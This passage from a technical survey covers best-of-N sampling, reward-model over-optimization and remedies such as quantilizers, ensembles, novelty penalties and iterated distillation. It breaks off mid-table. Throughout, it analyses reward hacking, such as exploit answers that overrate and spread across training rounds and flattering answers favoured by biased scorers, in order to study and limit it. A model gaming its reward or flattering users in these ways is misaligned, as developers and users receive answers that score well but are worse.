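Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning also uses the scores of attempts that don't rank first, so it will reinforce failures if the scorer gives many of them high marks. The second scorer was worse at separating successes from failures overall, and its scores were much less reliable as estimates of the chance of success. A developer who picks a reward model by its best-of-N results could therefore choose one unsuitable for training. With better scorers, Shum and colleagues improved both methods. Selecting among 32 attempts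 raised one agent from 51.6% to 62.0%, and adding the scorer to test-based reinforcement learning gained three points over tests alone.

The results of best-of-N are also easier to predict than those of reinforcement learning. They depend only on the reference policy and the scorer, so a developer can draw several thousand answers once and use them to estimate the results for every smaller N. *SimHack* (2026) argues that the initial policy alone is not enough to predict the results of reinforcement learning, because when reward hacking begins depends on the full training recipe. A policy that rarely exploits the reward at first may find an exploit during training and soon rely on it.

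Reinforcement learning can also make later selection less useful. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a drop in best-of-N quality at large N after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. A loss of variety in the model's answers could produce such a drop. Suppose a model solves each problem 10% of the time, and training makes it always solve half the problems and never solve the rest. Single-attempt accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, but with a perfect checker, best-of-50 accuracy falls from 99.5% to 50%. The paper's remedy is to train directly for the highest reward among several draws, which improved best-of-N results on coding tasks.

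## Selection rules that limit over-optimization

When the scorer is imperfect, answers often improve as N grows and then get worse past some point. A developer can respond by choosing N carefully, or by replacing best-of-N with a rule that tolerates a large N. Theoretical results differ on whether the replacement is worthwhile. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can fall well short of the best possible rule even with the best choice of N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that best-of-N is essentially optimal when N is well chosen. The two papers use different measures of error and of success.

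### Coverage and squared error

Both papers compare a selection rule with some better policy π*, such as one that always answers correctly. Selection can only compete with π* if the reference policy sometimes gives the answers that π* gives. Coverage measures how well it does so, and Huang and colleagues use two versions:

average coverage C = the average, over answers y drawn from π*, of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

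uniform coverage C_∞ = the largest value of the same ratio for any answer

Lower numbers are better. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time and π* gives only its right answers, in the same proportions, then the ratio is 10 for every answer π* gives, and both measures equal 10. The two measures can also differ greatly. Suppose π* gives one excellent answer once in 1,000 replies, the reference policy gives it once in a million, and the two policies otherwise match. Uniform coverage is then 1,000, while average coverage is about 2.

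Huang and colleagues describe the scorer by its average squared error ε², the average of (proxy reward − true reward)² over answers from the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the average true reward of best-of-N falls short of that of π* by at most

C/N + ε√N.

The first term covers the risk of drawing too few candidates to find a good one, and the second covers scoring errors. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the original model, so the average squared error on the answers it returns is at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest near N = 160, where it is about 0.19. By N = 10,000 the second term alone is 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

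These losses can occur. For any N, there is a problem with low average coverage in which best-of-N loses about ε^(2/3). The lowest loss that any rule could guarantee is proportional to ε√C. If the scorer's error falls to a thousandth, the lowest guaranteed loss also falls to a thousandth, but the loss of best-of-N may fall only to a hundredth.

Best-of-N matches the best possible rate if uniform coverage is low and N is about C_∞ × ln(1/ε). Huang and colleagues expect uniform coverage to be far worse than average coverage in general. They also point out that a developer may be unable to tell at what N the losses begin, especially for each prompt.

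### Ranking error and win rate

Sriraman and Block object to squared error because multiplying every score by ten can greatly increase the error without changing which answer best-of-N selects. In addition, reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so there may be no true numerical reward for the scores to match.

They measure the scorer by its pairwise error instead. This is the probability that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random reference answers is better, with a tie in only one of them counting as half a disagreement. They measure success by the win rate against the reference policy. For coverage, they use the share of π* that stays out of reach when no answer may become more than M times as likely:

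E_M = the sum, over all answers, of max(0, π*(y|x) − M × π_ref(y|x))

For the model that is right 10% of the time, E_5 is 0.5, because multiplying that rate by five makes it right only half the time. E_10 is zero, because multiplying the rate by ten makes it right every time.

Their main theorem bounds the loss in win rate by roughly N × (pairwise error) + E_N, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no selection rule can guarantee a loss smaller than about the lowest value of M × (pairwise error) + E_M over all M. With the right N, best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit and uses close to the minimum number of draws. But the upper bound grows with N, so too many draws can still lead to reward hacking.

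### Why both results hold

Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare answers whose true reward is much higher or lower than the scorer estimates. Such answers hardly affect the win rate. A policy that always returns an answer at the 99th percentile wins 99% of comparisons. Returning a one-in-a-million answer instead would add at most one percentage point, even if its reward were a hundred times as high.

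Low pairwise error also doesn't imply low squared error, or vice versa. Scores that are ten times too large have no pairwise error but can have a large squared error. If most answers are almost equally good, tiny random errors can scramble their order and cause a large pairwise error with a negligible squared error. Sriraman and Block prove that low pairwise error and good coverage in their sense can't guarantee a high average reward.

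The two goals coincide for tasks with only right and wrong answers, where the win rate is 50% plus half the gain in accuracy. Both papers find that best-of-N is optimal for these tasks if N is well tuned. For open-ended writing judged by comparison, Sriraman and Block's measure seems more natural, but it is a poor measure when mistakes differ in severity. A policy that wins 99% of comparisons and does serious harm in the other 1% has a higher win rate than one that wins 98% and never does harm.

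### Rejection sampling with a χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the stricter chi-squared divergence. The best policy under this penalty multiplies an answer's reference probability by

max(0, (r − t)/β),

where r is the answer's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier therefore grows in a straight line above the threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The program takes a prompt, N, β and the maximum possible score r_max, and then:

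1. draws N answers and scores them;
2. finds the t for which the multipliers of those answers average 1;
3. draws a second batch one answer at a time and accepts each with probability equal to its multiplier divided by (r_max − t)/β, the largest possible multiplier;
4. returns the first answer it accepts, or one further untested draw if it rejects all N.

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. An answer scoring 0.9 becomes five times as likely, and an answer scoring 1 becomes ten times as likely. The program needs ten draws on average in the second batch.

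A linear multiplier is much less sensitive to extreme scores. In the earlier example of one adversarial sentence with an enormous score, the KL-regularized optimum with β = 10 returned that sentence almost every time. With the same β, the χ² version returns it 1% of the time, and its ordinary sentences average about 85. Best-of-16 returned the adversarial sentence less often than the χ² version does, and its ordinary sentences had a higher average.

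With the right β, the method's loss is proportional to ε√C, the best possible rate. Increasing N beyond what the method needs never raises the loss above its guaranteed level. The right β is about ε/√C, but developers usually don't know ε or C.

Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 answers per prompt from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the smallest reward model, while InferenceTimePessimism left it roughly unchanged. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. The comparison favors InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers picked the best β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-N with a tuned N mostly did better in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of draws it needed.

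### A random pick from the top

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule. The program draws N answers, ranks them by score and returns a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, it picks at random from the ten highest-scoring answers. As N grows, the output approaches the reference policy restricted to its top 1/M of answers by score, which is the quantilizer that Taylor proposed for safer AI. Sriraman and Block derive the quantilizer differently, as the exact optimum under a penalty based on E_M.

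Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest score, and the scorer ranks all the others correctly. The table gives the true win rate against a single reference answer.

| N | Best-of-N | Random pick from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | 98.5% |

As N grows, best-of-N eventually returns a worthless answer almost every time. But under the top-1% rule, only 1% of the answers the program picks from are worthless, however large N becomes.

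The rule doesn't need true-reward labels to run, but the developer still has to choose M. A developer who kept only the top 0.01% in this example would, at large N, return almost only worthless answers. The extra draws also add very little here, since best-of-100 already wins 98% of comparisons. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where people don't need performance to hold up as N grows. Their paper, which is theoretical, also proves that the χ² method can have a win-rate loss many times larger than this rule's.

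### Smoothing the choice

Soft best-of-N, which picks among the candidates at random with a preference for high scores, offers another way to limit the pressure. Aminian and colleagues prove that if scores lie between 0 and R and the temperature is λ, the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most the logarithm of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × e^(−R/λ)).

This quantity also limits how much more likely any answer can become. As N grows, the limit approaches e^(R/λ). With R = 1 and λ = 0.2, no answer can become more than 148 times as likely, even with a million draws. The protection depends on the range of the scores, so it disappears if a few scores are enormous compared with λ.

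Aminian and colleagues also bound how far the true reward falls below the best achievable. For ordinary best-of-N, their bound depends on the scorer's largest error on any answer, however rare. Raising the temperature gives rare large errors less weight but adds another loss, because the program passes over the best candidate more often. If the errors are uneven enough, some intermediate temperature gives the smallest bound. If the scorer is exact, ordinary best-of-N has the smaller bound. These are upper limits on the losses, so a smaller bound suggests that a method does better but doesn't prove it.

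Their experiment fits this account. They sampled answers from a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model to prompts designed to expose safety problems, and used a language model to judge true quality. When they selected answers with a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and smoothing reduced the fall. The best temperature depends on how bad the scorer is, so a developer has to estimate that before choosing a temperature.

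### Tuning with true-reward labels

Khalaf and colleagues address the choice of settings directly. Their theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point leaves four possible patterns as N increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. Its input is a set of answers for which the developer has both proxy and true rewards. It converts each proxy score to a reward rank u, and then solves for the N at which the average of

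(true reward) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1)

over all ranks is zero. This average is the rate at which expected true reward changes with N, so it is zero at the peak. The program rounds the solution to a whole number. Similar equations give the best temperature for soft best-of-N.

For example, suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank up to the 98th percentile and is zero above it. A single draw has an average quality of 0.48. Best-of-7 reaches 0.74, and best-of-100 falls to 0.13. The equation gives N = 6.6, which rounds to 7, the optimal whole number.

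The method has two weak points as a piece of mathematics. If quality falls and then rises, the equation identifies the worst N rather than the best. And since quality can have several turning points, contrary to the theorem as stated, the solver may stop at the wrong one. A developer can avoid both problems by computing the average true reward for every N and choosing the highest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe an efficient way to do this. Sort K labeled answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The answer in position i wins in a fraction

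(i−1 choose N−1) / (K choose N)

of all possible groups of N answers, so these fractions serve as weights for the true rewards.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and then runs best-of-(n′ + 1). Since μ can be any positive number, a developer can set the strength of selection more finely than with a whole number N. When reward is measured by rank, the induced policy's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the optimal tilted policy with the same average reward. A large μ causes the same problems as a large N, so the method doesn't prevent hacking by itself.

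In a synthetic test, the researchers made the proxy and true rewards disagree on the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From around N = 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. In their experiments with trained reward models, tuning the temperature kept the reward at its peak as N grew. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was no selection.

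All of this requires true-reward labels. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once, using an AI judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. This can easily miss rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 has a badly inflated score, a set of 1,000 labeled answers has only about a 10% chance of containing one, so the calibration will usually recommend far too large an N.

### Lowering doubtful scores

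Other methods keep the rule of picking the highest score but reduce scores that look unreliable. The early versions used ensembles. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and tested three ways of combining their scores:

- the average of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five;
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five.

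With the average score, one model's large error can still determine which answer is selected. The lowest score is too high only if all five models overrate the answer.

The researchers selected among up to 12,500 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard for scoring them. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% when the preference labels were clean and about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble or penalizing variance eliminated the decline in gold score at large N, but averaging the scores still led to a decline when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning with PPO, taking the lowest score or penalizing variance reduced over-optimization, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty. Ensembles of four or five reward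 models were enough.

Training and running several reward models takes more compute than using one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less compute, in which the models share most of their weights or developers average the weights of several models into one.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use one reward model and a small second network that detects unfamiliar answers. The method, which they call caution, has a training stage and a selection stage:

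1. Draw ordinary answers from the language model and record the reward model's internal activations at a chosen layer.
2. Train the second network to predict those activations from the prompt and the answer.
3. For a new prompt, draw N answers and compute each one's reward and the second network's squared prediction error.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the reward, and return the answer with the highest result.

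The second network predicts well on answers like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones. Its training needs prompts but no human labels. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with the second network trained only on GSM8K prompts. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
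|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (other reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. One wordy answer with the wrong result and without the required final line ranked near the top of 1,000 candidates by reward alone, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On the two harder sets, the best approach was to ignore the reward model and return the candidate most like the generating model's ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. This suggests checking whether a reward model helps at all before tuning the penalty.

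Larger second networks predicted the activations more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, apparently because they were also accurate on unusual answers. The penalty applies to any unusual answer, so it can reject an excellent one.

### Errors that all the scorers share

Suppose each of five reward models overrates 1% of answers, and their errors are independent. All five overrate the same answer only once in 10 billion draws, so scoring each answer by the lowest of its five scores gives almost complete protection. Now suppose the models also share a bias that makes them all overrate one answer in 1,000. Best-of-1,000 will have at least one such answer among its candidates 63% of the time, and adding more models with the same bias won't help.

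Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward model ensembles generalized better when their members had separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in their fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble outperformed single reward models. But some forms of reward hacking survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors, which disagreement among them can't reveal.

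The other remedies can also miss the reward model's errors. Caution lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers, so it doesn't correct familiar ones that the reward model overrates. HedgeTune can detect a shared error if the true-reward labels are right, but if the labels come from an AI judge with the same bias as the proxy, HedgeTune will choose the wrong N. Even with correct labels, it can only reduce the amount of selection, since it has no better score to select by.

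Rules that limit how much more likely an answer can become work best against the reward model's errors on rare answers and do little about its errors on common ones. If half of a model's answers flatter the user and the reward model always scores flattering answers higher, best-of-4 already returns a flattering answer 94% of the time. Reducing that share while still using selection requires a scorer without that bias.

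## Training a model on its selected outputs

Best-of-N becomes training in the literal sense when a developer fine-tunes the model on the winning answers. This makes similar answers more likely on a single draw. The developer can then sample from the improved model, select again and fine-tune again. Because each round starts from the previous round's model, a few rounds that each use little compute can add up to far more selection than is feasible by sampling alone.

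### Expert iteration and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called this loop expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. The expert was a search program that simulated 10,000 games before each move, and the apprentice was a neural network that learned to predict the expert's moves without searching. The trained network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. A search guided by a network of this kind beat the original search in 97% of games, whereas the original with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The stronger search then produced better moves for the next network to copy. According to the paper, the speed of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert.

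With language models, best-of-N can serve as the expert. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, calls the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For each prompt, Meta drew several answers from its latest 70-billion-parameter model, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned on the kept answers. Early versions used only this method, and later ones followed it with PPO. Meta trained its smaller models on the large model's selected answers rather than their own.

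*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar procedure, typically with 10 to 30 answers per prompt. In newer pipelines for reasoning models, selection often comes after reinforcement learning. According to *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, developers first run reinforcement learning until it converges, then sample many answers and filter them for correctness and clarity. They combine up to hundreds of thousands of the remaining answers with older data, often for a total of about 800,000 examples, and fine-tune the model on the whole set. This broadens the range of tasks the model can handle while preserving its reasoning skills.

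### What repetition does

Suppose that fine-tuning copies the selected distribution perfectly and that the ranking of answers never changes. Measure each answer by its reward rank under the original model. The best of N draws from that model has a rank of at most q with probability q^N, and after perfect copying the same holds for a single draw from the new model. In the second round, all N draws from the new model must rank at or below q, which happens with probability (q^N)^N = q^(N²). After k rounds,

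P(rank ≤ q) = q^(N^k),

which is the distribution for best-of-N^k from the original model. A knockout tournament works the same way. If eight players have each won a group of eight, the best of them is the best of all 64.

Ten rounds of best-of-8 therefore match best-of-1,073,741,824, which has a KL divergence of 19.8 nats from the original model. A developer who uses 10,000 prompts draws 800,000 answers over the ten rounds, and each later reply takes one draw. Matching this with best-of-N sampling alone, without training, would take more than a billion draws per reply. Stiennon and colleagues' two final reinforcement learning policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats, which repeated best-of-8 would pass after eight and ten rounds respectively.

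The same arithmetic applies to errors in the score. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers uses a trick that makes it outscore every ordinary answer.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent N | KL divergence (nats) | Answers that use the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.0008% |
| 3 | 512 | 5.2 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 9.4 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 262,144 | 11.5 | 23% |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 13.6 | 88% |
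| 10 | 1,073,741,824 | 19.8 | over 99.99% |

Each round makes any answer at most eight times as likely as it was at the start of that round. These factors multiply, so after seven rounds this limit no longer restricts how likely a one-in-a-million answer can become. With repeated training, the compute needed for sampling therefore no longer limits selection pressure. If true quality peaks at best-of-100, for example, the developer passes the peak during the third round.

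### When the copy is imperfect

Fine-tuning doesn't copy a distribution exactly, but the effect of selection compounds over rounds even when the copy is poor. Suppose that after each round of best-of-8, the new model behaves like the selected distribution half the time and like its predecessor the other half. Each round then makes the top answers 4.5 times as likely, instead of eight times. After ten rounds, they are still 3.4 million times as likely as at the start.

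Chance also affects the result because the training set is finite. With 10,000 prompts and eight draws each, the one-in-a-million trick has only an 8% chance of appearing in the first round. If it appears, it scores highest in its group and becomes one of 10,000 training examples, a hundred times its original frequency. Otherwise, the training set contains no example of it. Two developers who follow the same procedure could therefore end up with different models.

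Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers too uniform. If the model learns to repeat one selected answer for each prompt, the next eight draws will be identical, and selection in later rounds will have no effect.

Training on selected outputs can also change a model in ways unrelated to the score. In *Llama 2*, Meta at first trained each version only on the highest-scoring answers from the previous version. Scores improved, but the third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed such losses by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. Best-of-N can't cause this kind of forgetting because it doesn't change the model. Training on filtered data may also pass on unwanted traits that the filter doesn't check for.

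The N^k rule also assumes a fixed ranking, whereas Meta scored each round with the best reward model it had at the time. If two rounds of best-of-8 use scorers whose rankings are unrelated, the result is only best-of-8 on each ranking, and the total divergence is 2.4 nats instead of 3.2. An output feature that only the first scorer overrates gains no further advantage in the second round. Real reward models share many of their errors, so replacing the scorer would usually help less than in this example. Meta compared its scores with those of a more general reward model trained on other data and found that they did not diverge. Meta suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason.

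### Distilling best-of-N directly

In principle, a model fine-tuned on enough answers selected by best-of-N will match best-of-N. But Gui and colleagues found that this improved their model only marginally, because a model trained this way learns slowly from a limited set of examples. The method also discards the losing answers. Their alternative, BoNBoN, uses both the best and the worst of n answers to each prompt.

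The contrastive part of the BoNBoN loss looks at how much the trained model favors the best answer over the worst, compared with the reference policy:

g = ln[π(best)/π(worst)] − ln[π_ref(best)/π_ref(worst)]

Under best-of-n, each answer's probability rises or falls by a factor of n · Q^(n−1), so g equals (n−1) times the difference between the two answers' values of ln Q. The average of ln Q is −1/n for the best of n answers and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The average of g is therefore

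(n−1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)),

or 18.15 for n = 8. The loss is the square of the difference between g and this number, averaged over the pairs. A developer doesn't have to tune the target, since n determines it.

With this loss alone, the model can reach the target by making both the best and worst answers less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. The lost probability then moves to other answers, which tended to be very long in the experiments. Gui and colleagues therefore add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answers, which keeps their probability high. They give the added loss a weight of 0.005, which makes the two parts contribute about equally.

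They describe best-of-n as the policy that minimizes both parts, but it only approximately minimizes the contrastive part. Under best-of-n, g varies from pair to pair, while the loss pushes g toward the same value for every pair. With n = 2, the exact minimizer of the contrastive part multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(2Q) and wins 65.7% of comparisons with the reference policy, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2.

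The researchers tested BoNBoN with n = 8 on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using dialogue and summarization tasks. In dialogue it won around 85% of comparisons with the original model, close to the theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8. DPO and a related method called IPO reached similar win rates only at settings that changed the answers much more, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. The researchers used an existing reward model as a substitute for true quality, both to build the training data and to judge the results. The experiment therefore shows how well BoNBoN copies that reward model's ranking, but can't show whether training on the ranking makes the answers worse.

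#### BOND

Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, minimizes the KL divergence between the model and the best-of-N distribution in both directions. Minimizing the first direction, which penalizes the model for missing answers that best-of-N would give, amounts to fine-tuning on winners and can leave the model's probability spread too widely. The other direction penalizes answers that best-of-N would rarely give. Minimizing it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with log rank as the reward, and can make the model collapse onto a few answers. In a summarization test, weighting the two directions equally reduced both divergences.

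The researchers also put the N^k rule to use. Their practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly distills best-of-2 from an "anchor," a copy of the model that follows it with a delay. For each prompt, the program:

1. draws two answers from the anchor and one from the current model;
2. fine-tunes the current model on the better of the anchor's two answers;
3. gives the current model's own answer a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise;
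4. moves the anchor's weights slightly toward those of the current model.

The number in the third step makes this crude reward equal log rank, on average, for a median answer. A median answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4, or ln 0.5, which is the log of its rank.

In the summarization test, single-round runs with N = 4, 8 and 16 stopped improving early, while repeated distillation of best-of-2 or best-of-4 continued to raise the reward. When J-BOND was used to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the model's divergence from the original grew steadily. Since the divergence of best-of-N grows only as ln N, this corresponds to exponential growth in the equivalent N. J-BOND also reached a higher reward for a given divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did at any of four penalty strengths.

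With a moving anchor, developers don't have to choose N in advance, which Sessa and colleagues consider an advantage. But developers must instead choose when to stop training, before over-optimization sets in, and they need some measure other than the reward to decide.

#### Variational best-of-N

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses PPO to minimize only the second of BOND's two divergences. N is a number in the formula, so raising it doesn't require more samples. However, the method must estimate each answer's rank by comparing it with a set of answers from the reference policy. For the paper's prompts, 250 reference answers gave much the same estimates as 600.

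With 250 reference answers, every answer that beats them all gets the same estimated rank, so the training signal is the same for all answers within roughly the top 0.4%. Setting N to a million would therefore not produce the selection pressure of best-of-1,000,000. Repeated distillation avoids this limit because its comparison answers come from a model that keeps improving.

The researchers first trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews, using many settings of each method. Of the settings with the best trade-offs between win rate and divergence, 50% came from variational best-of-N, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from PPO and BoNBoN. BoNBoN did much worse here than in its developers' tests, which used a larger model and different tasks.

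In a summarization experiment with N = 100, best-of-N earned a higher average reward than any of the trained models, and variational best-of-N came second. For one Reddit post, for example, the summaries scored 3.1 for the original model, 4.6 for PPO, 6.8 for variational best-of-N and 9.2 for best-of-N. One round of distillation thus recovered only part of the gain from selection. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that even a perfect round could do no better than best-of-N from the starting model.

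### When fine-tuning beats selection

A developer who can collect a fixed number of training examples could use them to fine-tune a model or to build a better scorer. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two options mathematically. In the first, the developer fine-tunes a model on n ideal answers. In the second, the developer collects n answers from an unmodified model, marks each one right or wrong, trains a scorer on the marked answers and runs best-of-N. Because the fine-tuning data come from an ideal source instead of from best-of-N winners, the paper compares training and selection in general.

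In this setup, each answer is a string of T bits, which a rule produces one bit at a time. Training picks the rule in a fixed collection that best fits the data.

If the collection contains the correct rule and the training answers follow it exactly, fine-tuning has the advantage, with an error at most proportional to (log T)/n. When only the last bit counts, as in a mathematics problem graded on its final answer, best-of-N can need a number of examples proportional to T, because learning to judge the last bit of a long answer can be much harder. When the whole answer has to match, best-of-N's error also grows only with log T.

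Fine-tuning can fail completely if the correct rule is missing from the collection. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case with only two rules, one that always gets the last bit right and one that always gets it wrong, and fine-tuning always picks the second. During training, the model predicts each bit from the correct bits before it, but in use it predicts from its own earlier bits, including its mistakes. Training also counts all bits equally, although only the last one is graded.

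Best-of-N is less affected by such a mismatch. Suppose the unmodified model is right half the time and the scorer, even with unlimited data, misjudges 1% of the model's answers. With N = 6, the chance that the scorer misjudges at least one candidate is at most 6%, and the chance that no candidate is right is 1.6%. Best-of-N therefore returns a right answer at least 92% of the time.

Selection can also outperform fine-tuning when the correct rule is available but the training answers vary at random. In another constructed case, fine-tuning needs a number of examples proportional to T, while best-of-N needs a number that doesn't grow with T. This case resembles fine-tuning on long solutions that passed a check of the final answer, since the final answers are all correct but the steps differ.

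These failures are worst cases in a very simple setting, so they show what can happen but not how often. Somerstep and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when the model can represent the task well and best-of-N when it can't. They expect fine-tuning to improve relative to best-of-N as models become more flexible, especially on tasks with long answers.

### Training for later selection

Distillation trains a model so that users no longer need best-of-N. A developer who plans to keep using best-of-N can instead train the model to supply good candidates for it. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) does this by maximizing the average reward of the best of N draws.

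This concentrates training on hard problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each draw and the checker is perfect, best-of-N solves it with probability 1 − (1−p)^N. A small increase in p raises that probability by about N(1−p)^(N−1) times the increase. With N = 32, that factor is 23 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and practically zero for one it solves half the time.

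It can also reward variety at the expense of the single best guess. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and the model can't predict which will work on a given problem. For a single draw, the best policy always uses the first method and is right 60% of the time. For best-of-2 with a perfect checker, the best policy uses the first method on 60% of draws and the second on the rest. This policy is right 76% of the time with two draws but 52% of the time with one.

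In experiments by Chow and colleagues, training a model for best-of-N selection didn't reduce its single-draw accuracy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems. Training for best-of-32 with a learned scorer raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% and single-draw accuracy from 22% to 26%. Both could improve, apparently because the original model was far enough from its best. Training for a perfect checker raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 draws from 60% to 67%. On programming tasks, the share solved within 16 draws rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

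With a learned scorer, this kind of training can also counteract scoring errors. The reward depends on whether the selected answer is correct, so the model learns to avoid wrong answers that the scorer would choose. This works only where the developer can check correctness during training, and it ties the model to a particular scorer. In the experiments, best-of-32 accuracy improved much less when the researchers trained with the exact reward and then selected with the learned scorer.

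Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *InfAlign* that, for any known selection procedure, the best policy to train is the solution of an ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning problem with a transformed reward. The best policy is the one with the highest win rate after selection for a given KL penalty. For best-of-4, a reward of e^(10Q) comes close to the optimum, while the rewards Q and ln Q, which suit a single draw, do not.

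e^(10Q) mostly rewards excellent answers, whereas log rank mostly penalizes bad ones. Moving an answer from the bottom to the median adds less than 1% of the possible gain in reward, while moving it from the 90th percentile to the top adds 63%. Bad candidates do little harm because best-of-4 usually discards them. In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models, the transformed reward improved best-of-4 win rates over the strongest competing method by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarization.

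The same theory covers an attacker who asks for many answers and keeps the most harmful one. Balashankar and colleagues model this as worst-of-N, where the best training reward instead focuses on avoiding the lowest-ranked answers. Training with this reward improved win rates under this kind of attack by up to 5%.

A model trained for best-of-N selection may do badly when sampled only once, and vice versa. An extreme example is a model that gives an excellent answer half the time and a terrible one the other half. With a reliable scorer, best-of-4 returns a terrible answer about 6% of the time. If the developer later drops the selection step to save computation, the rate rises to 50%, and an attacker who keeps the worst of four answers gets a terrible one about 94% of the time.

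## Whether selecting is safer than changing the weights

A developer can use an imperfect score to choose among a model's answers or to retrain the model. Some researchers expect choosing to give better answers, even when both methods raise the score by the same amount. They argue that choosing preserves the original link between score and quality, while retraining can break it.

This argument took shape in December 2022, in comments on a forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from people's ratings or a model of them. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, wrote that RLHF didn't seem worse than other ways of getting a model to be helpful, such as prompting or filtering its answers. A commenter named davidad replied with an argument in four steps:

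1. Human ratings are wrong in systematic ways. For example, raters prefer an impressive but made-up explanation to "I don't know."
2. A model trained to predict internet text reproduces some of the correlations in that text. Writing that looks well reasoned, for instance, also tends to be consistent.
3. Reinforcement learning pushes the model toward whatever raters reward, which breaks these correlations.
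4. Filtering picks from text that still has the correlations, so the answers that look good are more likely to be good.

Best-of-N is a filter in this sense. Shlegeris agreed with the first two steps but was unsure about the other two.

### Two bell curves and three modules

In the same thread, Erik Jenner gave a simple example of how training could do worse. Suppose X and Y follow bell curves and are positively correlated. We can sample 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, which will probably have a high Y too. Or we can change the distribution so that a single draw usually has an X that high. Whether Y is also high then depends on how we changed the distribution.

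Suppose an answer's rating X and its quality Y each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. In the table's training rows, only the averages change.

| Method | Average rating | Average quality | KL divergence (nats) |
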